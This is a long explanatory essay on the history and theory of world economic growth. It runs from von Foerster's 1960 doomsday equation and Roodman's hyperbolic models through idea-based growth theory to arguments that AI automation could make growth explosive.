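The .87 corresponds to mid-November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He added that the paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects that the three chose the date first, somewhat informally, and then fitted the rest of the curve to it.

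Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the population to become infinite. According to Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster was using the equation to make a point. He thought technology would keep feeding everyone, so later generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Their paper called for a way to hold family size to just above two children.

The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's data.

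| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula: growth per year since the previous row | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 8.7% | 1.2% |

For three decades, there were more people alive than the formula predicted. Alan MacEachern, a historian quoted by Gibbs, says the formula lost accuracy around 1993, and Willms says population was still ahead of the prediction at the halfway point in 1994. A plot in *End of the world in 2026?* shows actual and predicted population diverging around 2000. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that when the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion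 people and many governments were worried about too few births.

The growth columns show the theory failing earlier than the population totals do. Its central claim was that growth would keep speeding up, but growth slowed slightly in the 1970s and was well below the formula's prediction by the 1980s. Few people would have noticed from the totals, because population was about 9% above the prediction in 1960 and stayed above it until the early 1990s.

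Cohen says the formula failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited by Roodman. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the failure to the lack of any limit on resources in the equation. That is a sensible criticism of the mathematics, but it does not fit what happened, because births per woman fell while people were getting richer. World output per person rose about three and a half times between 1960 and 2019 in Roodman's data. Even if people had not chosen to have fewer children, population could not have kept following the formula, which by 2019 required growth of more than 12% a year, far faster than women can bear children.

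### Kremer's regression

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the idea a firmer basis with a model in which more people produce more inventions, which raise output and so support more people. If income per person stays near subsistence, the model reduces to von Foerster's equation. Kremer tested it on a population series going back a million years. He compared the growth rate in each interval between two dates with the population at the start of that interval, and looked for the value of B that best explained the differences in growth rates.

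Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate was 1.22 for data that stop in 1960, with a standard error of 0.11, and 1.03 in another version of the regression. Stopping in 1960 leaves out the fall in births, which is reasonable for testing a theory of the pre-modern world but makes the estimate a poor guide to what comes next.

Roodman objects mainly to how Kremer handles chance. Kremer's regression applies the equation to each interval and then adds a random error. But if growth depends on size, an epidemic that shrinks the population also slows growth in the following centuries, and an early stroke of luck speeds it up. Small shocks can therefore push a hyperbolic path very far off course. Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's.

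### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. His model lets chance act at every moment:

growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

The constant δ covers losses and gains unrelated to size, such as knowledge that people forget. Because of the shocks, the same equation could have produced many different histories. For any starting level of output, the model gives the probability of every level at every later date. Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made the actual record most probable.

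He mildly prefers a version with 35 observations of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, spaced about ten years apart after 1950. This version gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In simulations that start from the 2019 level, GWP reaches infinity by 2047 half of the time, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

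That last number measures certainty assuming the model is right. Other versions of the model and other data give quite different dates.

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
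| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date when output becomes infinite in Roodman's model. He lowered every observation by his measure of its uncertainty, which cuts the oldest by almost two-thirds, and the date moved only to 2050. Raising them all in the same way moved it to 2043. His decision not to use yearly data after 1950 matters much more, because using it would make his preferred date 26 years later. He has a fair reason for avoiding yearly data, since output tends to bounce back after a recession and that pattern can make the model underestimate the link between size and growth.

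The model does badly further back in time. Fitted to yearly data for the full million years, it gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off, and they took off in only one of a batch of 99 simulated histories. Roodman offers two explanations. One is that humanity may have been very lucky, and only the descendants of a lucky species could study the question. The other is that the model leaves out something important, which he says it surely does. The model also fits income per person poorly. In the median simulation starting in 10,000 BCE, income per person reaches infinity by about 6600 BCE.

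A statistical test firmly rejects constant growth since 10,000 BCE. This does little to support continuous acceleration, because hardly anyone believes growth has been constant. The main alternative is that growth jumped suddenly once or twice, which the test does not examine.

### A date that keeps moving

Roodman reports two results that count against his forecast. The more important is the run of low observations since 1960. For each observation, he calculated where actual output lay within the range predicted from the previous one, and from 1960 onwards each result was lower than the last. Random shocks would scatter the results above and below the middle of the range, so a steady decline suggests that growth no longer follows the equation. A formal test for such patterns rejects the preferred version, with a p-value of 0.007.

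At 2019's level of output, his fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. This gap is why his median date of 2047 is earlier than the 2060 of the worked example, which uses the same B but starts from actual growth.

The date of infinity also moves later as data accumulate. With data up to 2000, the median year was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, so infinity went from 31 years away to 28. This happens because, under the formula for the years left, the time remaining stays constant if the growth rate does, so the date moves a year later every year. With B = 0.55 and growth at 2025's rate of 3.5%, infinity is about 53 years away, in 2078.

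Von Foerster and his colleagues had argued for their equation by showing that estimates of its doomsday would have converged over the centuries. They calculated that Charlemagne, using what he could have known about population, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Estimates should converge in this way if growth is truly hyperbolic, but since the 1960s the estimated date has moved later.

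### Did growth speed up before industry?

Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a hyperbolic trend even before 1960. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), he finds very little support for the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change explains that at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

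Much of Garfinkel's case is about the quality of the data. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological series, which roughly estimate a region's population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. These often show bursts of growth in particular places and periods, and he thinks the better-founded series are weak evidence against a smooth acceleration. When he fitted the growth equation to world population up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate.

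Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, and any B above zero leads to infinity, so rejecting B = 1 shows only that Kremer's version was too strong. He also pointed out that claims like "roughly proportional" cannot be falsified until someone specifies how large and how regular the errors may be. Garfinkel accepted both points. He said that B above zero was the more important hypothesis, and that he had focused on 1 partly because the radiocarbon data are too crude to distinguish a value like 0.5 from zero. He also proposed that, with perfect data for 5000 BCE to 1700, an estimate significantly below 0.5 would count against the hyperbolic view.

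Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had argued for continuous acceleration, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would remove the apparent speed-up. But he thought some acceleration before industry was still likely. If output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace since 10,000 BCE would have raised it 13,000-fold before the year 1, whereas Roodman's series has it rising about 49-fold. If output only doubled in those 1,700 years, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which he found much more plausible. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether the estimate for the year 1 is roughly right. Garfinkel answered that even a real burst in one millennium might be a random fluctuation.

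Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about which view to favour by default when the data are this poor. Christiano favours the smooth curve because it is simpler. A series of three exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit much better, but he thinks it fits terribly after 1500, the period with the best records. Garfinkel replied that data from this period cannot settle the matter, because a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same as the smooth curve.

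Garfinkel gives more weight to historians' accounts of how the change happened. Most of the prominent economic historians he has read describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. It began in Britain, which had a tiny share of the world's population, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people as Britain, made almost no technical progress in the same period. If larger populations invent more, China should have progressed faster. Garfinkel also applies Kremer's theory to a world of hunter-gatherers as populous as today's, though he admits this is unfair. The theory implies that they would soon be inventing faster than modern societies do, which is hard to believe.

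The British case is good evidence against the idea that population size alone sets the pace of growth, but weaker evidence against a smooth curve for the world as a whole. Christiano suggests that world growth appears to jump when a small region that has long been growing faster than the rest becomes large enough to affect the total. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who joined the discussion, describes how separate boosts can also produce a steady trend. Each invention gives a limited boost that fades as it spreads, and many such boosts close together make the trend steady. The same history can therefore look smooth or jumpy depending on how closely one looks.

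Roodman himself is open to the idea that growth accelerated in separate episodes, because nineteenth-century growth was faster than his model predicted. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

### Does the shape of the past matter for the future?

The three agree more about the future than about the past. Garfinkel notes that even if growth simply jumped twice, a forecaster with no other information should think at least one more jump is more likely than not. He considers that probability lower than a hyperbolic trend would imply, but far from low. Christiano sums up his reading of history as "maybe, maybe not", and says none of Garfinkel's findings would change it. He thinks history is mainly evidence against assuming that the future must resemble the last few decades. Roodman likewise sees no clear reason why a history of separate episodes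 should make runaway growth less likely.

This agreement is about whether growth will ever accelerate again. Predicting when depends heavily on the shape of past growth. A hyperbolic curve implies a date, but two past jumps thousands of years apart are almost no help in predicting the next twenty years unless one adds a rule about their timing, as Hanson does. Anyone who uses history to argue that a transition is close is relying on the smooth curve or on such a rule.

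Christiano proposes that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. If so, historical evidence should be weighted by doublings of output rather than by years, and recent decades count far more than ancient centuries. This helps the hyperbolic view by making the uncertain early record less important, but it also makes the slowdown harder to dismiss. In Roodman's data, output doubled about 3.1 times between 1960 and 2019, and about 3.2 times between the year 1 and 1820. The six decades after 1960, which saw no acceleration, therefore count for about as much as those eighteen centuries.

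A related flaw in Roodman's model, noted in another comment in the same discussion, is that it treats shocks as independent, although one doubling with little acceleration probably makes another more likely. Allowing for this would spread the possible dates much more widely and, after sixty slow years, move many of them later.

### What an infinity in a model can mean

Output cannot be infinite, so the equation must stop working before its final date. Roodman lists three things it ignores that would matter by then. Inventions and factories take time to build, but the equation feeds each gain back into growth instantly. People would change how much they save and invest as the world changed. The supply of energy also has a physical limit.

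Growth might not level off gently. Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up natural resources that recover slowly. Output accelerated as before, then resources collapsed and output fell to nearly zero. He concludes that the infinities are a sign of instability, which could end in a boom or a disaster. World population shows a third possibility. Its curve also pointed to infinity, but growth slowed before the date when the curve would have reached it. A projection to infinity is therefore good evidence that a trend will end, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will replace it.

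In a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Kremer adapted, growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity at any date. Over a few decades, its curve can look almost the same as one that does reach infinity, so rejecting infinity as absurd does not rule out very fast growth.

The infinity does spoil the common practice of averaging over possible outcomes. Roodman points out that giving his model even a tiny weight alongside conventional forecasts makes expected future output infinite. Any physical cap on output makes the average finite again, but the average then depends mostly on where the cap is set. The probability of reaching a particular growth rate by a particular year is more useful.

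If world output follows the hyperbolic path that reaches infinity in 2060, growth will pass 30% a year in about 2053, when the economy will be about 25 times its 2019 size. The path also requires output to double between 2019 and 2032 and to grow by about 5.5% in 2026, compared with the OECD's latest forecast of 3.2%.

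## Why growth sped up, then held steady

The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows faster, is that more people find more ideas, everyone can use those ideas, and for most of history the extra output fed a larger population. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at close to 2% a year, and this steadiness is harder to explain than the earlier acceleration.

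### Ideas, people and land

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) gives the example of an employer who wants to give a million workers a computer and a spreadsheet program. The employer needs a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once.

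If a firm builds an exact copy of its factory, with as much land and as many machines and workers, its output doubles. Both factories can use the same blueprint. If the firm also improves the blueprint, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas rather than the number of ideas per person.

Before industrialization, the feedback loop depended on food. A better plough raised the harvest, and the extra food led to a larger population, as Malthus described. With more people who might think of the next improvement, it tended to come sooner.

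A little algebra shows when this makes growth accelerate. As in the model of English wages, let income per person be A/L^α, with A for technology, L for population and α for the importance of land. If population always grows until income returns to subsistence, A must rise in proportion to L^α. Let technology grow according to

growth rate of A = c · L^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add to discovery and is below 1 if they often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. Replacing A with L^α makes the growth rate proportional to L^(λ − αβ).

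Growth therefore speeds up with population whenever λ is greater than αβ. With λ = 1 and β = 0, growth doubles when population doubles, as in the equation used by von Foerster and Kremer. Roodman points out that growth can also accelerate while discoveries are getting harder, if population rises enough to compensate.

This condition may not always have held. Charles Jones puts β at about 3 for the modern United States, taking λ as 1, and at that value the condition holds only if α is below a third. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α was 0.54 in England in 1760. For the loop to have sped up growth in an economy like that one, β must have been below about 1.9, meaning improvements were easier to find than they are now. That is plausible, but nobody has data on research effort in 1760 that could confirm it.

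### When richer families had fewer children

Open Philanthropy dates the change from large families to small ones, called the demographic transition, to about 1880. Women who would once have had four or five children had three, and later two. In a theory by Oded Galor and David Weil, technical progress makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each for longer.

The demographic transition ended the link in the model between technology (A) and population (L). New ideas still came from people, but higher output no longer led to more people, so growth no longer led to faster growth. Poorer countries went through this change much later, and world population growth and world output growth both peaked in the 1960s.

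This is the best available explanation for the run of low observations in Roodman's data since 1960. It is also a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend the old curve, because the mechanism that most plausibly produced the curve has stopped working.

### Steady growth from ever more researchers

Charles Jones's model describes what happens once population no longer responds to output. Research produces new ideas at the rate

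new ideas per year = R^λ · A^φ

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. If φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers make new ones, as microscopes did. If φ is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and each new one takes more work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

This has the same form as the earlier equation, with β = 1 − φ. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of ideas. In the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than population, which grows at rate n, so

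long-run growth = λ · n / (1 − φ)

In the simplest version of the model, income per person grows at this rate too. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research within the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

If λ = 1, φ = −2 and the population grows by 1% a year, long-run income growth per person is 1% divided by 3, or about 0.33% a year. Over seventy years, the number of researchers doubles and the stock of ideas rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so people are 26% richer. If their incomes grew by 2% a year instead, they would be four times as rich.

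In this model, moving more people into research raises growth only temporarily. If a country doubles the share of its people who do research, growth jumps and then gradually returns to its old rate, leaving income 26% higher than it would have been. With β = 3, an economy whose growth in ideas has risen from 1% to 2% loses half of that gain in about 14 years.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

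The case for a negative φ comes from comparing research effort with results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) does this for the US economy and for particular products, companies and industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This growth of 35% a year lasted four decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

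If research had stayed as productive as it was in the early 1970s, the growth rate of chip density would have risen 18-fold as well. Instead, the growth rate stayed the same. Research effort doubled about four times while density doubled about twenty times, which gives a β of 4/20, or 0.2.

Chips are the mildest case in the study. Jones reports β values of around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and about 3 for the whole US economy. With β = 3, once productivity has doubled, maintaining the same percentage growth takes eight times as many researchers, compared with only 15% more in chips.

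"Harder" means harder in percentage terms. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, objects that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling had to add vastly more transistors than the first. It is hardly surprising that this took more people. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it doesn't change the forecast, because sustaining a constant percentage growth rate still requires more and more researchers.

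Newer evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in turning ideas into growth rather than in finding them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, had fallen. A patent is a loose measure of an idea, since firms can split one invention into several patents or patent smaller ones. If Fort and colleagues are right, policymakers should look at what happens to inventions after firms patent them. The distinction matters less for long-run forecasts, because A in Jones's model is in practice measured productivity, and on either account a given amount of research now raises it by less.

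### Why frontier growth stayed near 2%

US population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s, but income per person has kept growing at nearly the same rate. If long-run growth depends on population growth, income growth should have slowed a great deal. With Jones's preferred numbers, population growth's contribution to it would have fallen from about one percentage point a year to less than a quarter of a point.

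Part of the answer is that US population is the wrong thing to count. Jones notes that nobody thinks Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through ideas invented there, and the same is true of the US to a lesser degree. Over these two centuries, many more countries began doing research, and Americans used the results.

Jones also argues that other sources of growth made up the difference. He divides the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per person since 1950 as follows.

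| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, nearly a year per decade, and an extra year raises a worker's output by about 5%. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62% as more women took jobs. The figure for better use of workers comes mostly from research on the decline in discrimination that had kept talented women and Black Americans out of skilled occupations.

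Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the last two rows are the weakest. The data show roughly how much ideas contributed in total (one percentage point), but not how much research effort grew as distinct from how much growth each extra researcher brings. The split between the two rows follows from his assumption that income rises with the cube root of the number of researchers.

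On this account, more than 80% of recent growth came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely. There is a limit to how much time people can spend in school, and American schooling levels have been roughly flat since the 1990s. More schooling also cannot replace adding researchers indefinitely, because twenty years of education gives each researcher a fixed, one-time improvement.

The share of people who do research is much further from its limit. When Jones wrote, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people did research, or about one in 700. If that share grew by 2% a year, the rate he infers for recent decades, it would take about 180 years to reach one in twenty.

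The accounting shows where the growth came from but doesn't explain why it was so steady. Rising schooling and research would have had to replace the lost contribution of population at about the right speed for generations. Nothing in the model makes this happen, so the steadiness may be a coincidence. Roodman argues that steady growth is the real puzzle, because standard models produce it only when economists build it into their assumptions. He cannot rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or the beginning of a slowdown.

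### Growth by constant additions

Frontier growth may not have held steady as a percentage. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In the United States since 1947, the yearly increase has been about 2.45% of the 1947 level. After forty years productivity had doubled, so the same increase was only about 1.2% of the level at that time. On this view, economists see a productivity slowdown only because they expected exponential growth.

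Income per person still rises by larger amounts each year, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest in more capital for each worker, but its percentage growth rate falls slowly towards zero. Philippon compares forecasts for US output from 2020 to 2060, holding population constant. Output doubles in the exponential model and rises by 59% in the additive model.

His simplest test fits both models to data for 1947 to 1983 and uses them to predict the years up to 2019. The additive model's straight line comes close, while the exponential curve ends up far too high. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026; Callum Jones, not Charles) runs a more formal test. It gives the additive model a starting probability of only 10% and updates that probability according to how well each model forecasts US productivity ten years ahead. The evidence is inconclusive up to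 about 1960, but by 2022 the additive model's probability is close to 1. That model also forecasts better in all but one of 23 countries since 1950.

Productivity in Taiwan and South Korea has also followed nearly straight lines, even during their fastest growth. China's record is ambiguous because its productivity took off around 1980 after a long stagnation. In a July 2026 revision, Callum Jones and colleagues use the phrase "strong evidence" only for the United States and describe the international data only as consistent with the additive model.

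The main statistical objection to the additive model is that its advantage comes mostly from how it handles volatility. *Report likelihood ratios*, a blog post on Philippon's original paper, finds that the additive model makes the US data since 1954 about 50 times more probable than the other model does. But US growth also became less erratic over that period, and an additive model predicts this automatically, because a random shock of the same size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. When both models allow volatility to decline, the ratio falls to 1.56, which would raise someone's confidence in the additive model from 50% to only 61%.

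The 2026 paper partly answers this. Callum Jones and colleagues let volatility change between periods in both models and still find strong support for the additive one. When they compare only the forecasts, ignoring each model's uncertainty estimates, the additive model's typical error is about a third smaller. They concede that a curve bending upwards less sharply than an exponential might fit as well as the straight line.

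A single straight line does not fit longer periods, so Philippon adds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The yearly additions to productivity were larger after each break. In the United States they more than tripled after the early 1930s, once electricity and the combustion engine were in wide use. Philippon accepts that three upward bends in three centuries look a lot like acceleration, and proposes a mixed model in which growth is additive within an era and each year brings a 0.5 to 1% chance of a new era. At those odds, the chance of a new era within twenty years is between 10 and 18%. The largest of the three past breaks raised productivity growth to only about 3.3% a year, so a similar break would fall far short of explosive growth.

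The additive model also leaves the role of research unexplained. If people produce ideas, many more researchers should produce larger yearly additions, but the additions have stayed the same size. Charles Jones's equation can reconcile the two. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the yearly addition stays constant if the number of researchers quadruples while productivity doubles. For that to happen over forty years, research employment must grow about 3.5% a year, and in the United States it grew 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003. The match is rough, since the two economists measure productivity differently. But if the match is not a coincidence, steady additions depend on research continuing to expand, and they will shrink when that expansion stops.

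### Slower, steady or faster

These theories predict that growth will slow if nothing new happens. Research employment in the richer countries grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. If the number of researchers stopped growing, Jones's equation with β = 3 implies that growth in ideas would fall from 1% a year to 0.25% after a century.

A shrinking population would be worse. In the late 2010s women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year for ever, then under the same equation the stock of ideas would never rise more than 59% above its starting level. Jones calls this the "empty planet" scenario, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

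Growth near 2% could still last for decades, because much talent goes unused. Jones estimates that if development in China, India and elsewhere multiplied the number of researchers worldwide by three to seven, income would eventually be 44 to 91% higher. Half of that gain, spread over a century, would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points a year over the next century. Together with the 0.3 points from population growth, these gains would produce growth of at most about 1% a year, so 2% growth would also need other sources.

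For growth to accelerate again as it did before 1880, some input used to produce ideas would have to grow with output. Population probably won't, because fertility has kept falling as countries grow richer. Capital already grows with output, but Open Philanthropy explains that capital and technology together have not had increasing returns without a matching rise in labour. That would change if capital could do researchers' work, which is why most current predictions of a new acceleration depend on AI.

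## The argument that machine labour would speed growth up again

The loop that sped growth up for most of history broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that could do people's work might restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them. Tom Davidson made the best-known case for this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The argument has four premises:

1. Labour is the input that stopped growing with output.
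2. Machines could do nearly all of labour's tasks, including research.
3. Firms can build those machines out of output, so the number of machines can grow as fast as the economy.
4. Returns to all inputs together, ideas included, are increasing, so twice as much of everything yields more than twice the output.

If all four premises are true, growth accelerates. The history of births and incomes supports the first, but that matters less if something other than the number of workers drives growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) concede that institutions may be more fundamental, in which case a larger workforce would achieve less. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

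### When machines do all the work

Take the extreme case in which machines do every job and technology never improves. Output Y is then proportional to the stock of capital K. Saving adds to the stock and wear reduces it, so

growth = s · (Y/K) − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, people save 25% and 5% of capital wears out. Growth is then 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, which is about what the world economy manages already. An economy could automate every job and grow no faster than it does today.

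Growth is much faster if machines are cheap relative to what they produce. If a machine produces output worth its own cost in one year, Y/K equals 1 and growth rises to 20%.

| Time a machine takes to produce its own cost | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 years | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1 year | 20% | 35% |
| 6 months | 45% | 75% |

Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate that cost. In their model, workers (human or digital) combine with ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, and technology again stands still. They find that growth passes 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 · s^(10/7). Rearranging their condition gives

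growth ≈ 30% · s · (150,000/m)^0.7

where m is the cost of one digital worker in dollars. A tenfold fall in cost therefore raises growth fivefold. (The formula leaves out depreciation, which they assume is small.)

They put m at about $15,000. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, and divide that by the roughly 2 × 10^18 operations a year that each dollar of hardware bought. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough for 30% growth.

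The weak part is the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If AI needed a hundred times as much to do a person's work, the same formula would give growth of 1.2%. Hardware has become cheaper since 2023, which raises the growth estimate, but m covers only chips and electricity, not the robots needed for physical work.

The model also leaves each digital worker with very little ordinary capital. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into digital workers and 30% into everything else, which leaves about $6,400 of other capital for each digital worker. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, an American worker has about $424,000. Their formula implies that someone with so little equipment would still produce more than a quarter as much as an American does now. That is believable for a programmer but not for a truck driver. If equipment and labour replace each other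 less easily than the formula assumes, growth will be slower.

### How fast factories can copy themselves

These formulas let a new machine start work as soon as somebody pays for it. If a factory takes T years to build, the factories that open today come from investment made T years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g then has to satisfy

g = s · (Y/K) · e^(−gT) − δ

A two-year construction time cuts growth from 20% to 14% if machines produce output worth their own cost in a year, and from 45% to 25% if they do so in six months. Erdil and Besiroglu also tested delays, by spreading each investment over time, and report only a minor reduction in growth. The calculation here uses a harsher assumption, that nothing works until the two years are up, which cuts growth from 30% to 19%.

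Delays are the biggest problem for the most extreme forecasts. Hanson's extrapolation has the economy doubling every two weeks. If factories took a year to build, each machine would have to produce several billion times its own cost every year to sustain that rate, so construction would have to take days instead.

AI hardware shows how fast one industry can expand when investors are eager. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist, about twelve times the American labour force. The estimate assumes that the agents run on cheap models, which cannot do most people's jobs. Chip factories can buy power, buildings and metals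 from an economy much larger than themselves. For the whole economy to grow as fast as AI hardware, those supplies would have to expand just as quickly.

### When machines do only some of the work

Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model to study the years before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they were surprised by how early growth takes off in it. In the model, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%.

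A simpler calculation helps to explain such numbers. By default, GATE treats tasks as fairly poor substitutes for one another. With the same degree of substitution and no inputs other than tasks, output could rise to at most about 2.5 times its starting level if machines supplied unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and the people they displaced moved to the other 70%. Reaching that level in five years would take growth of 20% a year, and growth would then stop unless machines could do more tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu count a rapid burst of automation among their three routes to explosive growth, but it may produce only a one-off rise in output.

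Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and still becomes explosive at around full automation.

GATE's near-term results are far higher than other forecasts and current investment plans. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The OECD forecasts 3.3%. The model also puts the best amount of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. This figure is so high because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would justify a huge outlay.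 Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it could just as well be evidence that GATE underestimates the cost of automation. They accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and that it does not explicitly model robotics or the time new technology takes to spread. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity, an omission that lowers its forecasts.

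Direct tests of the second premise are rare, because few employers grade AI on their own work. Epoch AI did so with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average in October. In a smaller trial in February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it. The improvement looks fast, though the two trials used different tasks. A report that is two-thirds right may take a person as long to repair as to write, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of the job. The trials also didn't include any physical tasks.

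### When automated research makes growth explode

With technology fixed, growth settles at a constant rate, however high. For it to keep accelerating, ideas have to improve too. Let machines do the research as well as the production, so that research effort R grows in proportion to output, and use the same equation for ideas as in Charles Jones's model:

Y = A · K^κ

growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

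A is technology, c is a constant, and κ measures how much output rises with extra capital while technology stays the same. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find.

Technology can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that it grows λ/β times as fast as output. Capital, meanwhile, grows as fast as output and adds κ times that rate. Each 1% of growth therefore feeds back κ + λ/β per cent. If

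κ + λ/β > 1

every round of growth leads to a larger one, and growth explodes. If the sum is below 1, growth fades.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw on work by Bloom and colleagues to put λ/β at about 0.32 for the US economy, so any κ above 0.68 is enough to make growth explode. Economists usually set κ to 1, since a second set of identical factories, run by identical machines, should double output. With κ at 1, growth explodes even though ideas get much harder to find.

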